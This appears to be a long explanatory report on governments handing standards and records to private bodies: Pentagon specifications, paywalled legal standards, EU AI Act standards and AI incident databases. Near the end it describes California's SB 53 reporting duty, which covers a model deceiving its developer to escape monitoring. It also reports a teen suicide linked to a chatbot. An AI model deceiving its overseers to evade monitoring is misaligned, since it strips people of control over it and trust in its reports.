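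By early 2001 the Pentagon had reviewed more than 29,000 documents, cancelled more than 9,600 of them and kept another 8,100 only for existing equipment, according to the Defense Standardization Program Office's *Defense Standardization Program Journal* (2001). It had replaced 3,500 of the cancelled documents, but some of the replacements were its own performance specifications and handbooks, so private bodies took over fewer than 3,500. About 6,100 had no replacement. Many of those were probably no longer needed, but where a document still mattered, the government had withdrawn without finding a steward for it.

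Some officials also went further than the order required. A speaker named Lowell, whose remarks the National Academies published, complained that people had misread it as an instruction to get rid of every military specification. Lowell added that the government needed to take part in private committees but had provided no money for it. If the government stops writing its own standards and does not take part in the committees that write them, it has little say in what it will buy.

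### The savings

The Pentagon expected the change to save close to $1 billion a year, Government Executive reported. Reformers could also cite a study by the consultants Coopers and Lybrand, which estimated that military rules and oversight raised prices by 18 per cent. The estimate came from asking managers at ten contractors' sites what they would save by using the best commercial practices instead. It included the effects of auditing and pricing laws as well as specifications, and did not count any benefits of the rules.

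GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996) compared the 18 per cent with the savings that ten contractors in a trial programme thought they could make. They aimed to save about $119 million on work worth $9.6 billion, or 1.2 per cent. Some of the rules made good business sense, and the contractors would have imposed similar ones on themselves. The Pentagon called it "pure speculation" to judge the reform on such early results, and one site was aiming for 5 per cent. That objection was reasonable in 1996. But the billion dollars and the 1.2 per cent were both forecasts, so neither shows what the reform eventually saved.

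### What happened to reliability

One of the cancelled documents, MIL-STD-785B, covered how contractors should plan for reliability. From 1980 it recommended reliability growth, in which engineers test a system throughout development, find out why it fails and fix the causes while the design is still easy to change. In military data from 1980 to 1988, programmes using the method increased the average time between failures fourfold.

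If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a mission of length *t* without one is

P = e^(−t/M)

where M is the average time between failures. Raising M from 25 hours to 100 raises the chance of getting through a ten-hour mission from 67 per cent to 90 per cent.

The Pentagon cancelled the standard on 30 July 1998. The cancellation notice, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Program for Systems and Equipment Development and Production* (1998), referred users to "various national and international documents" without naming any. The Pentagon had cancelled a related standard on predicting reliability in May. That notice, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Modeling & Prediction* (1998), offered no replacement either.

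Ten years later the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, looked into why so many new weapons were failing their final tests. Its *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) found that about half the programmes completing these tests since 2000 had failed them, most often because the equipment was unreliable. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to fix such problems. The board found that most development contracts had dropped reliability growth, the practice of finding and fixing causes of failure during development, in the mid-to-late 1990s. It recommended a new military standard that contracts could cite.

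### Did the hand-over cause the decline?

In the largest programmes, 41 per cent of operational tests met the reliability requirement between 1985 and 1990, but only 20 per cent did between 1996 and 2000, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). Most tests were therefore already failing while the old standard was in force, and dropping it probably doesn't explain why the pass rate then fell by half. The Pentagon cancelled the standard in the middle of the second period, and large weapons take many years to develop, so most of those tested by 2000 must have been designed largely under the old rules. Perry's order could have affected them before the cancellation, because it encouraged contractors to propose private alternatives in existing contracts too, but probably not early enough to cause so large a fall.

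Other counts give quite different results.

| Tests | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest programmes, 1985–90 | Met reliability requirement | 41% |
| Largest programmes, 1996–2000 | Met reliability requirement | 20% |
| Largest Army programmes, 1997–2006 | Met reliability requirement | About 33% |
| Navy programmes, 1999–2007 | Judged suitable for use | 67% |
| Programmes overseen by the Pentagon's test office, 1997–2013 | Met reliability requirement | 56% |

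The last figure comes from *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems*, by Bell, Avery and Wells, who work at a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The National Research Council also reported that only 30 per cent of 170 systems tested since 1985 had failed to show the required reliability. The counts cover different programmes and treat results differently, so the fall from 41 to 20 per cent may overstate the decline.

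Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept testing for reliability growth after the reform, which makes them close to a control group. The Defense Science Board found high failure rates among many of them too, so something other than a lack of this testing was evidently going wrong.

The most likely explanation is the loss of staff. Congress ordered four successive cuts to the Pentagon's purchasing workforce in the late 1990s. Between 1991 and 2007, the Army's testing command went from 1,836 soldiers to 61 and lost nearly half its civilians. One purchasing organisation cut its reliability staff from 50 to 5. The board doubted that the reform was directly to blame, and suggested that lost expertise and short-sighted attempts to save money might explain why reliability growth had stopped.

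The Navy cut its development testers by only about 10 per cent, and its results look better than the Army's. That fits the staffing explanation, although suitability is a broader measure than reliability, and ships differ from tanks. But *Reforming Mil-Specs* (Lorell, Drezner and Lowell, 2001) describes how the Navy also struggled to carry out the specification reform. The Navy kept more of its testers and probably more of its old specifications, so comparing it with the Army cannot separate the effects of the two.

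A private association released a replacement standard, GEIA-STD-0009, in November 2008, and the Pentagon adopted it for voluntary use the following August, according to SAE's *Reliability Program Handbook*. The Pentagon also introduced policies that pushed programmes to plan for reliability. Bell and colleagues found that the share with a reliability growth strategy rose from 55 per cent in plans approved before July 2008 to 92 per cent in those from 2012 and 2013, but the share meeting their requirements did not improve. Some programmes had drawn up their growth curves only because the test office asked for them. The survey came early, since large weapons begun under the new policies were still years from completion, but it suggests that a good standard is of little use without people who know how to apply it.

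The cancellation probably made an existing problem worse. The Pentagon gave up its standards while it was losing its specialists, which was when it needed the standards most, because even an inexperienced official can copy a standard into a contract and insist that the supplier follow it. Perry's order had also told the services to reduce direct oversight and to replace some government testing and inspection with private standards. The Pentagon also had no adequate private standard for reliability planning for ten years, so its experience doesn't show that private standards make weapons unreliable.

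The Pentagon has not gone back to writing all its standards itself. In an article first published in 2011, the director of its standards office expected it to reinstate fewer than a dozen military standards, if any, and said that nearly a third of the documents in its database were private (Saunders 2016). Saunders conceded that some private standards were inadequate, partly because the Pentagon had wanted to give contractors so much freedom that committees wrote guidance where they should have written requirements. The Defense Standardization Program's *Military Standards and Specifications Requiring Defense Standardization Council Approval* (2011) lists cancelled documents that can be reinstated only with a senior council's permission.

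### Selling a text that has become law

Writers of private standards often volunteer, but somebody has to pay for editors, meetings and ballots. ASTM and many similar bodies raise much of this money by selling copies. Saunders pointed out that military standards were never free either, because taxpayers had paid the experts who wrote them. But the public could read those standards without paying again. When a regulation cites a private standard, people may have to buy part of the law before they can obey or criticise it.

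Public.Resource.Org, a small American non-profit, began putting such standards online for free. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting standards incorporated into law was fair use, an exception to copyright, if it was not done for profit. The court left open whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

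The standards bodies had warned that free copies would destroy their income, but they could not show that years of free posting had reduced their sales. One reason may be that engineers want the latest edition, while the law often cites an old one. If so, free copies are a greater threat to sales when the law cites the latest edition.

The argument has continued in Congress and other courts. In 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a commercial company that posts building codes, to take down ASTM's standards while ASTM's case against it went ahead, and ASTM appealed. The standards bodies have also backed a bill, the Pro Codes Act, which would protect their copyright if they let people read the incorporated text online for free. It won a majority in the House in July 2024, but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure, and its supporters reintroduced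 it in 2025. Reading a standard on a screen is enough for a curious citizen, but a website that blocks copying is less useful to a researcher who wants to search and compare hundreds of standards.

In Europe, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on detecting nickel. The Commission refused, citing commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal in Case C-588/21 P. It held that such standards form part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for withholding them.

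The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards or order the Commission to publish them all. But it unsettled ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose texts Europe often adopts, and later that year they sued the Commission over the release of standards based on their work. If they stopped sharing new texts with Europe, European committees would have to write more of their own, which would be slow and expensive.

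The case for free access to AI standards is strong, because the people affected include job applicants and patients as well as engineers, and many AI developers are small. But a standards body that loses its sales needs other income to keep its committees meeting. That income could come from a levy, like the one for accounting standards, or from public grants.

### Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on private standards. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, good enough data and effective human oversight. The Act does not set numerical thresholds for most of these requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their members are Europe's national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.

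National bodies send experts to the committee and vote on its texts. Most experts need an employer to pay for their time, which favours large companies and consultancies. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and said that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can attend and comment but have no vote of their own. The campaigners oppose corporate influence on principle, and their count does not show that any company distorted a text. But deciding how many job applicants software may wrongly reject is partly a political choice, and engineers are not entitled to make it just because they know how the software works.

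The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the deadline, partly because existing international standards mostly help an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The committee therefore had to write new texts on subjects such as quality management, and its members had little experience of writing tests for the right to equal treatment.

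In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by having small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by letting a text skip the final vote if it had passed its public consultation and first vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves months, but it removes one chance to catch mistakes and gives members who disagree less opportunity to persuade others. Once a standard is finished, products that follow it are still not presumed lawful until the Commission has checked the standard and cited it in the Official Journal.

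The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed to link their start to the arrival of standards and other guidance, but the resulting amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, set fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The delay spared companies from guessing what the law required. It also showed that a private committee can unintentionally hold up a public law by finishing its work late. Fixed dates reduce that problem, because companies will have to comply whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators postpone the duties again.

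If CEN and CENELEC fail, the Commission can also write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance as a standard. The Act allows this only under certain conditions, for example if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or do too little to protect fundamental rights. The Commission must withdraw its specifications once it cites a suitable standard on the same subject. It is useful for the Commission to keep this power, but extending the deadline is much easier, because the Commission would need its own experts to write the specifications and many of the best-qualified people are already on the committee.

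None of these standards deals mainly with the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission had independent experts write a code of practice for those, which they finished in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for such models until standards exist. The code took less than a year to write, so a private committee is not the only way to get a detailed text. But the code has no permanent committee to keep it current, and developers may decline to sign it.

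Europe's results matter elsewhere too, because few other governments have binding rules that a standard could add detail to. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions and found that only 22 per cent of their provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

### Drafts from NIST

The United States tries to help private standards bodies start sooner. In 2025 NIST began piloting "zero drafts". Its staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a fairly complete text and offer it to one of these bodies as a starting point. That year NIST published outlines for two early drafts, one on how developers should document models and data and the other on how they should test AI systems.

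This avoids one of the Pentagon's mistakes, because the government prepares a text before asking another body to maintain it. It also lets people influence a standard without spending several years on a committee. But once a private body accepts a draft, its members can change any part of the text, and a company that lost an argument during NIST's consultation can raise it again in the committee. NIST therefore needs staff to follow its drafts through the meetings, which Lowell said the Pentagon had failed to fund.

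The scheme may produce better standards sooner, but private bodies do not have to accept the drafts, and companies can ignore the finished standards unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires them.

### Who can change or copy a standard

The hand-over of a standard changes who may alter the text as well as who does the work.

| Text | Who can revise it | Who can withdraw it | Who can adapt it |
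|---|---|---|---|
| Military specification | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Generally anyone |
| Private standard cited in US law | The private body | The private body, but the cited edition remains law | Generally only those with the owner's permission |
| European standard cited under the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | CEN and CENELEC; the Commission can remove its legal effect | Generally only those with the owner's permission |
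| NIST draft | NIST, or a private body that accepts it | NIST, for its own version | Generally anyone |

The right to adapt a text matters most when its owner neglects it. Federal employees' work has no copyright in the United States, so engineers unhappy with a military specification could publish an improved version. To improve a private standard, they would usually have to persuade its owner or start again. The American ruling on fair use lets people post the law, but it does not let a rival committee publish its own edition of a standard. If a private body spoiled or abandoned its version of a NIST draft, anyone could return to NIST's text and adapt it.

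Free copying could also let several groups revise the same AI safety standard, and a company could then choose the easiest version and still claim to meet "the" standard. A government can prevent this by citing one edition from one body, but that makes the body harder to replace.

A private standard can outlast its publisher. The association behind GEIA-STD-0009 merged with others, and the standard later passed to SAE, an engineering society, which has kept it in print. A less useful standard might not have found a new publisher. When nobody takes over a standard, an American regulation that cites it stays in force, so companies must still follow the old edition. But no committee will correct its errors or explain unclear clauses, and copies may be hard to find.

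A regulation based on a private standard can become outdated even when the standard's owner keeps revising it. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, still has a rule on flammable liquids based on a private fire code from 1969, which the code's owner has since revised many times. As a partial remedy, OSHA does not fine an employer who breaks the old rule by following a newer standard that protects workers at least as well. This works well enough for fuel storage, which changes slowly.

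Continuing to cite an old standard in law would work much less well for AI, because a test that was demanding when a committee chose it may be easy for every model two years later. A developer could then pass the test and claim compliance while its model did things the test never covered. The European Commission can remove the citation, which ends the presumption of compliance but leaves the legal duty in place. An American agency normally has to amend its regulation, which can take years. An agency that cites an AI standard could avoid some of this delay by giving the citation an expiry date and getting the standard's owner to agree in advance that the agency may revise the text if the committee stops meeting.

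## Who holds incident databases

AI tests and safety standards go out of date, but a record of failures becomes more useful as it grows, because people can look for patterns across decades. They can do this only if each identifier always refers to the same event and the keeper applies one definition of an incident throughout, or at least marks when the definition changed. Somebody also has to pay for years of dull work, such as merging duplicates and correcting old entries.

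Getting good reports is often hard, because the people who know most about a failure may have helped to cause it and could lose a job or a lawsuit by describing it. Some databases avoid this problem by using only public sources, mostly news stories. Anyone can check their entries, but these databases miss incidents that journalists never hear about, and they seldom explain causes. Others collect reports in confidence. This brings in near misses and frank accounts of mistakes, but outsiders have to trust the keeper's editing.

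### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA recounts in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

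The FAA decided to collect such warnings from the whole industry. But it also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that they would not trust it with reports of their mistakes, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore paid NASA, which did aviation research but had no power over anyone's licence, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and is still running.

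Pilots send most reports, but anyone can, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for more detail. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also remove anything else that could identify the reporter. If a report suggests a serious hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

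Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, a federal regulation forbids the FAA to use their reports as evidence against them. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule by accident, reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The FAA can still find the pilot at fault, and the waiver does not apply if the event shows that the pilot is not competent to fly. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly and can use the stamped strip to prove having done so.

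By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. It now usually gets over 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports.

These figures do not show how dangerous flying is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Several people on one flight may also each send one, and a rise may mean only that more pilots have heard of the waiver. The reports are better for finding hazards than for counting them. NASA says they contributed to the 1981 rule that limits cockpit talk to essentials at critical stages of flight, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

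Under this arrangement, one government agency keeps the reports and another regulates. NASA still depends on the FAA's money, so the FAA could cut the system's funding if it disliked the alerts. It has not done so in 50 years, perhaps because pilots' unions and airlines also value the reports and would object.

### The disaster record after NOAA

The record of billion-dollar disasters had no such protection when NOAA dropped it in 2025. Adam Smith, who led the work, told Bloomberg that he left the agency voluntarily that April after pressure to stop the work, according to Carrier Management (2025). Climate Central, his new employer, relaunched the record on 22 October with the same method and the full archive from 1980, but the new data initially ran only to June 2025.

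Hiring Smith probably mattered as much as copying the archive. He had spent 15 years at NOAA combining and checking figures from more than a dozen public and private sources, according to Climate Central's *Adam Smith*. A written method rarely covers every judgement in such work, such as what to do when two sources disagree about the same storm. But continuing the record now depends heavily on one person, and Climate Central will eventually need somebody else who can make those judgements.

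Good Morning America reported that NOAA had used some data that organisations outside government could not get. If Climate Central has had to find substitutes, its estimates may differ from NOAA's even though the method is the same. It could check for this by recalculating the estimates for some older disasters from the new sources alone.

The record also lost its official standing. An official who cites Climate Central instead of NOAA can't rely on a government agency's authority and may have to defend the source. Senate Democrats have tried to revive the government's version, so Climate Central's version has not satisfied everyone who used the record.

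NOAA's list ended with 403 disasters, according to Senator Welch's office. By March 2026 Climate Central listed 431, with a total cost of more than $3.1 trillion. Some of the 28 additional entries may be older disasters, because the billion-dollar threshold applies after adjustment for inflation. A storm that cost $980 million in one year's prices will cross it once prices have risen by just over 2 per cent. The count for past decades can therefore grow even if the definition stays the same, and comparisons between editions of the list have to allow for this.

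### A public database that does less

A government can also keep a database open while doing less for it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database takes entries from the CVE catalogue and adds details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST used to aim to add these details to every entry, but since 15 April 2026 it has promised them only for some. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a 263 per cent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025.

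NIST still gives priority to three groups of flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *NIST to Stop Rating Non-Priority Flaws Due to Volume Increase* (2026): those on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 presidential order classed as critical. It lists the rest, but marks them "lowest priority" and has not scheduled work on them. It did the same with its backlog from before March 2026, which had been growing since early 2024.

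NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but it still could not clear its backlog. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

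If the staff cannot process everything, it is sensible to start with flaws that attackers are already using. NIST also labelled the entries it was leaving unprocessed and let users ask it to process particular ones. But it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that numbered the flaw has supplied one. That organisation is often the software's maker, which has a reason to call the flaw minor, and NIST's score used to be an independent second opinion. A hospital whose software falls outside the three groups may now have only the maker's score to judge how urgent a repair is.

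### The AI Incident Database

The best-known record of AI failures has always been privately held. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began it in late 2018, after noticing that aviation learned from its accidents while AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. McGregor explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, helped at first, and that the Responsible AI Collaborative, founded for the purpose, now maintains it.

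Editors at the AI Incident Database collect public reports, mostly news stories, and group those about the same event under one incident number. They added 108 incident numbers in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and 148 in the three months to July. By mid-November the database had reached at least number 1828, 210 more than at the end of July.

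The growth partly reflects how the editors spend their time. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and then worked backwards through the local press. This preserved cases that the international press had mostly missed. At least 15 of the 148 incident numbers added by July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. That does not mean Kosovo had a tenth of the world's AI incidents, and Atherton warns readers against that kind of conclusion.

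The same batch includes incidents dated as early as 2020, so the totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also cautions. Stanford HAI (2026) published a figure of 362 incidents for 2025, which counts those that editors had found by a certain date. Six of the Kosovo cases happened in 2025 but did not receive incident numbers until mid-2026.

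Other research that relies on the database has the same gaps. MIT's tracker, for example, uses language models to sort the database's incidents into categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. Such checks can improve the sorting, but they can't add incidents that nobody submitted.

### Paying for the editors

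More than 400,000 people used the database in 2025, but it has little money. In November, users downloaded the equivalent of 80,000 complete copies, and hosting costs jumped the next month. McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026) argues that philanthropy suits new projects better than maintenance, and proposes seeking funding from companies that help others comply with AI rules. A one-year trial led by the company Trustible offers sponsors early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database".

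Compliance companies are safer sponsors than AI developers because the database mostly records others' failures. But they sell more when AI looks riskier, so they may prefer a broad definition of an incident, or more work on the kinds of failure their products address. The editors could reduce this risk by publishing sponsors' requests and excluding sponsors from decisions about definitions. Nothing suggests that a sponsor has influenced an entry so far.

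Volunteers submit incidents for the public's benefit, and some may object if paying companies get early access to the results. Delaying public release by a few days would do little harm in most cases, but it would matter if the incident involved a fault that other users could still avoid.

The Digital Safety Research Institute also helped the database by taking over development of its code, according to the AI Incident Database. The institute is part of UL Research Institutes, which has its roots in product testing. This help lowers the cost of running the site, but editors still have to read dozens of reports and decide whether they describe one event or several.

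### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, leaves much of this editing to language models. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's five steps.

1. A commercial service reads more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that have nothing to do with AI harms. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
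3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label of the event.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

This is fast and cheap. The monitor grew from about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026 to 19,565 in early December, adding about 25 a day. According to figures in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, it counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had found for all of 2025.

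The two totals measure different things. On 2 December 2026 the monitor listed Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity as a hazard. Its incidents that day included a lawsuit in which a Dutch company, Icecat, accuses OpenAI of copying its product data, although no court had ruled on the claim. Another entry that day covered Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over pirated books, which had apparently returned to the news because of a Croatian author.

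The OECD uses OpenAI's models to determine what counts as an incident, including when OpenAI is the company accused. There is no sign that this has biased the labels, but the OECD could check a sample with another company's model. Companies also withdraw old models, and labels produced by a replacement may differ even if the written definition stays the same. The OECD introduced its present method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. It would have to do that again after each change of model to keep its yearly figures comparable.

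### One death, several entries

On 28 February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. His mother sued that October, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The AI Incident Database groups 38 reports about the case in one entry, *Incident 826*, dated to the day of his death.

The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the boy's death: *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (November 2024), *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (December 2024) and *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (October 2025). A fourth, *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (March 2026), does not name him but probably concerns the same death.

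| Year | Entries in the AI Incident Database | Entries found in the OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 0 | Probably 1 |

The likely cause is that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries, so news of a lawsuit, hearing or settlement can create a new entry for an old case. The monitor can also merge separate cases. The October 2025 entry also covers a 16-year-old's death, so two deaths share one identifier.

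Repeated entries can make AI harm appear to rise when it is steady. Suppose that 100 new harms occur every year, and that ten of each year's cases return to the news once in every later year. A database that gives each return a new entry will count 100 in the first year, 110 in the second and 120 in the third, and its count will keep rising by ten a year.

Definitions cause a separate problem. In 2026 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones on freeways. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups 13 such events under number 1547 and gives them the date of the earliest, 11 April. The OECD monitor's entry, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), is dated 18 June, when the recall was in the news. Counting events would therefore give 13, but counting entries would give one, in April or June depending on the database.

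The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident and, since changing its definitions in 2022, has called a mere risk of harm an "issue". The OECD keeps "incident" for actual harm and calls a plausible risk of harm a "hazard". If Waymo's cars hurt nobody and damaged nothing, the same events count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but only as a hazard under the OECD's.

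Both definitions are reasonable. Near misses are useful to engineers, and a count of actual harm is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how many people AI has hurt. But adding the two databases' counts together, or switching from one to the other halfway through a chart, would give a meaningless figure. Comparison would be much easier if each database recorded the other's identifiers. Some OECD entries already have a section for matches in other databases.

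The monitor is better evidence of press attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it this way, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

### Why companies stay silent

AI companies know far more about their failures than journalists do, because they have the logs and the engineers. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared set of databases, but after eight years this has mostly not happened. Companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about written accounts of how a product hurt someone, because plaintiffs can use them as evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits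 were pending.

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer. But if companies went no further, AI would be roughly where aviation was before the TWA crash, when an airline could warn only its own pilots. The practice could also make it harder for injured people to find out what a company knew.

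The FAA's waiver for pilots who report incidents does not transfer directly to companies, because it protects a pilot's licence but does not protect an airline from passengers who sue. It also excludes accidents. An AI version would work more easily for individual engineers, who could report a near miss to a body with no power to punish them or their employer. They would also need protection from their employer, who may recognise the event even if the report doesn't name them.

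Governments have been slow to fill the gap. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a standardised American reporting system in which several agencies would share data. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the main terms and start with voluntary reports. McGregor recommends beginning with security incidents, because governments already collect reports of software flaws and companies are used to the process. That is probably the easiest way to start, but it would leave out deaths like the one in Florida, where nobody had attacked the system.

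### What the law makes companies report

California and the European Union already require some incident reports. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

| Duty | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
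| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market regulators |

California's definition is narrow and would not have covered the Florida death. It covers injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test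 designed to provoke it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights and deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. But the two reporting duties do not cover every AI product, and a companion chatbot may fall outside both. Regulators will probably receive few reports about high-risk systems until the EU's postponed rules for them take effect.

The public will see very little of the incident reports filed in California or the EU. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary without names. In the EU, national regulators pass reports on high-risk systems to the Commission, and the regulators and the Commission must protect confidential information. The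 AI Act does not create a public register of incidents.

California's emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general enforces the law, a separation similar to aviation's. But California does not waive penalties for developers in return for reporting. The law protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and the public can also report critical incidents, so the state need not rely entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

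Mandatory reports can still feed a public record if the law allows it. The 13 Waymo events are in the AI Incident Database because the company had to file a recall notice with the federal road safety regulator, which publishes such notices. The filing gave the database's editors a list of events and an exact vehicle count, 3,871, which they could hardly have compiled from news stories alone.

Removing names will also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies train models large enough for California's law to cover. If the state's summary described an incident in enough detail for other developers to learn from it, many of them would guess whose model was involved. They would learn little from totals alone about how to prevent another incident.
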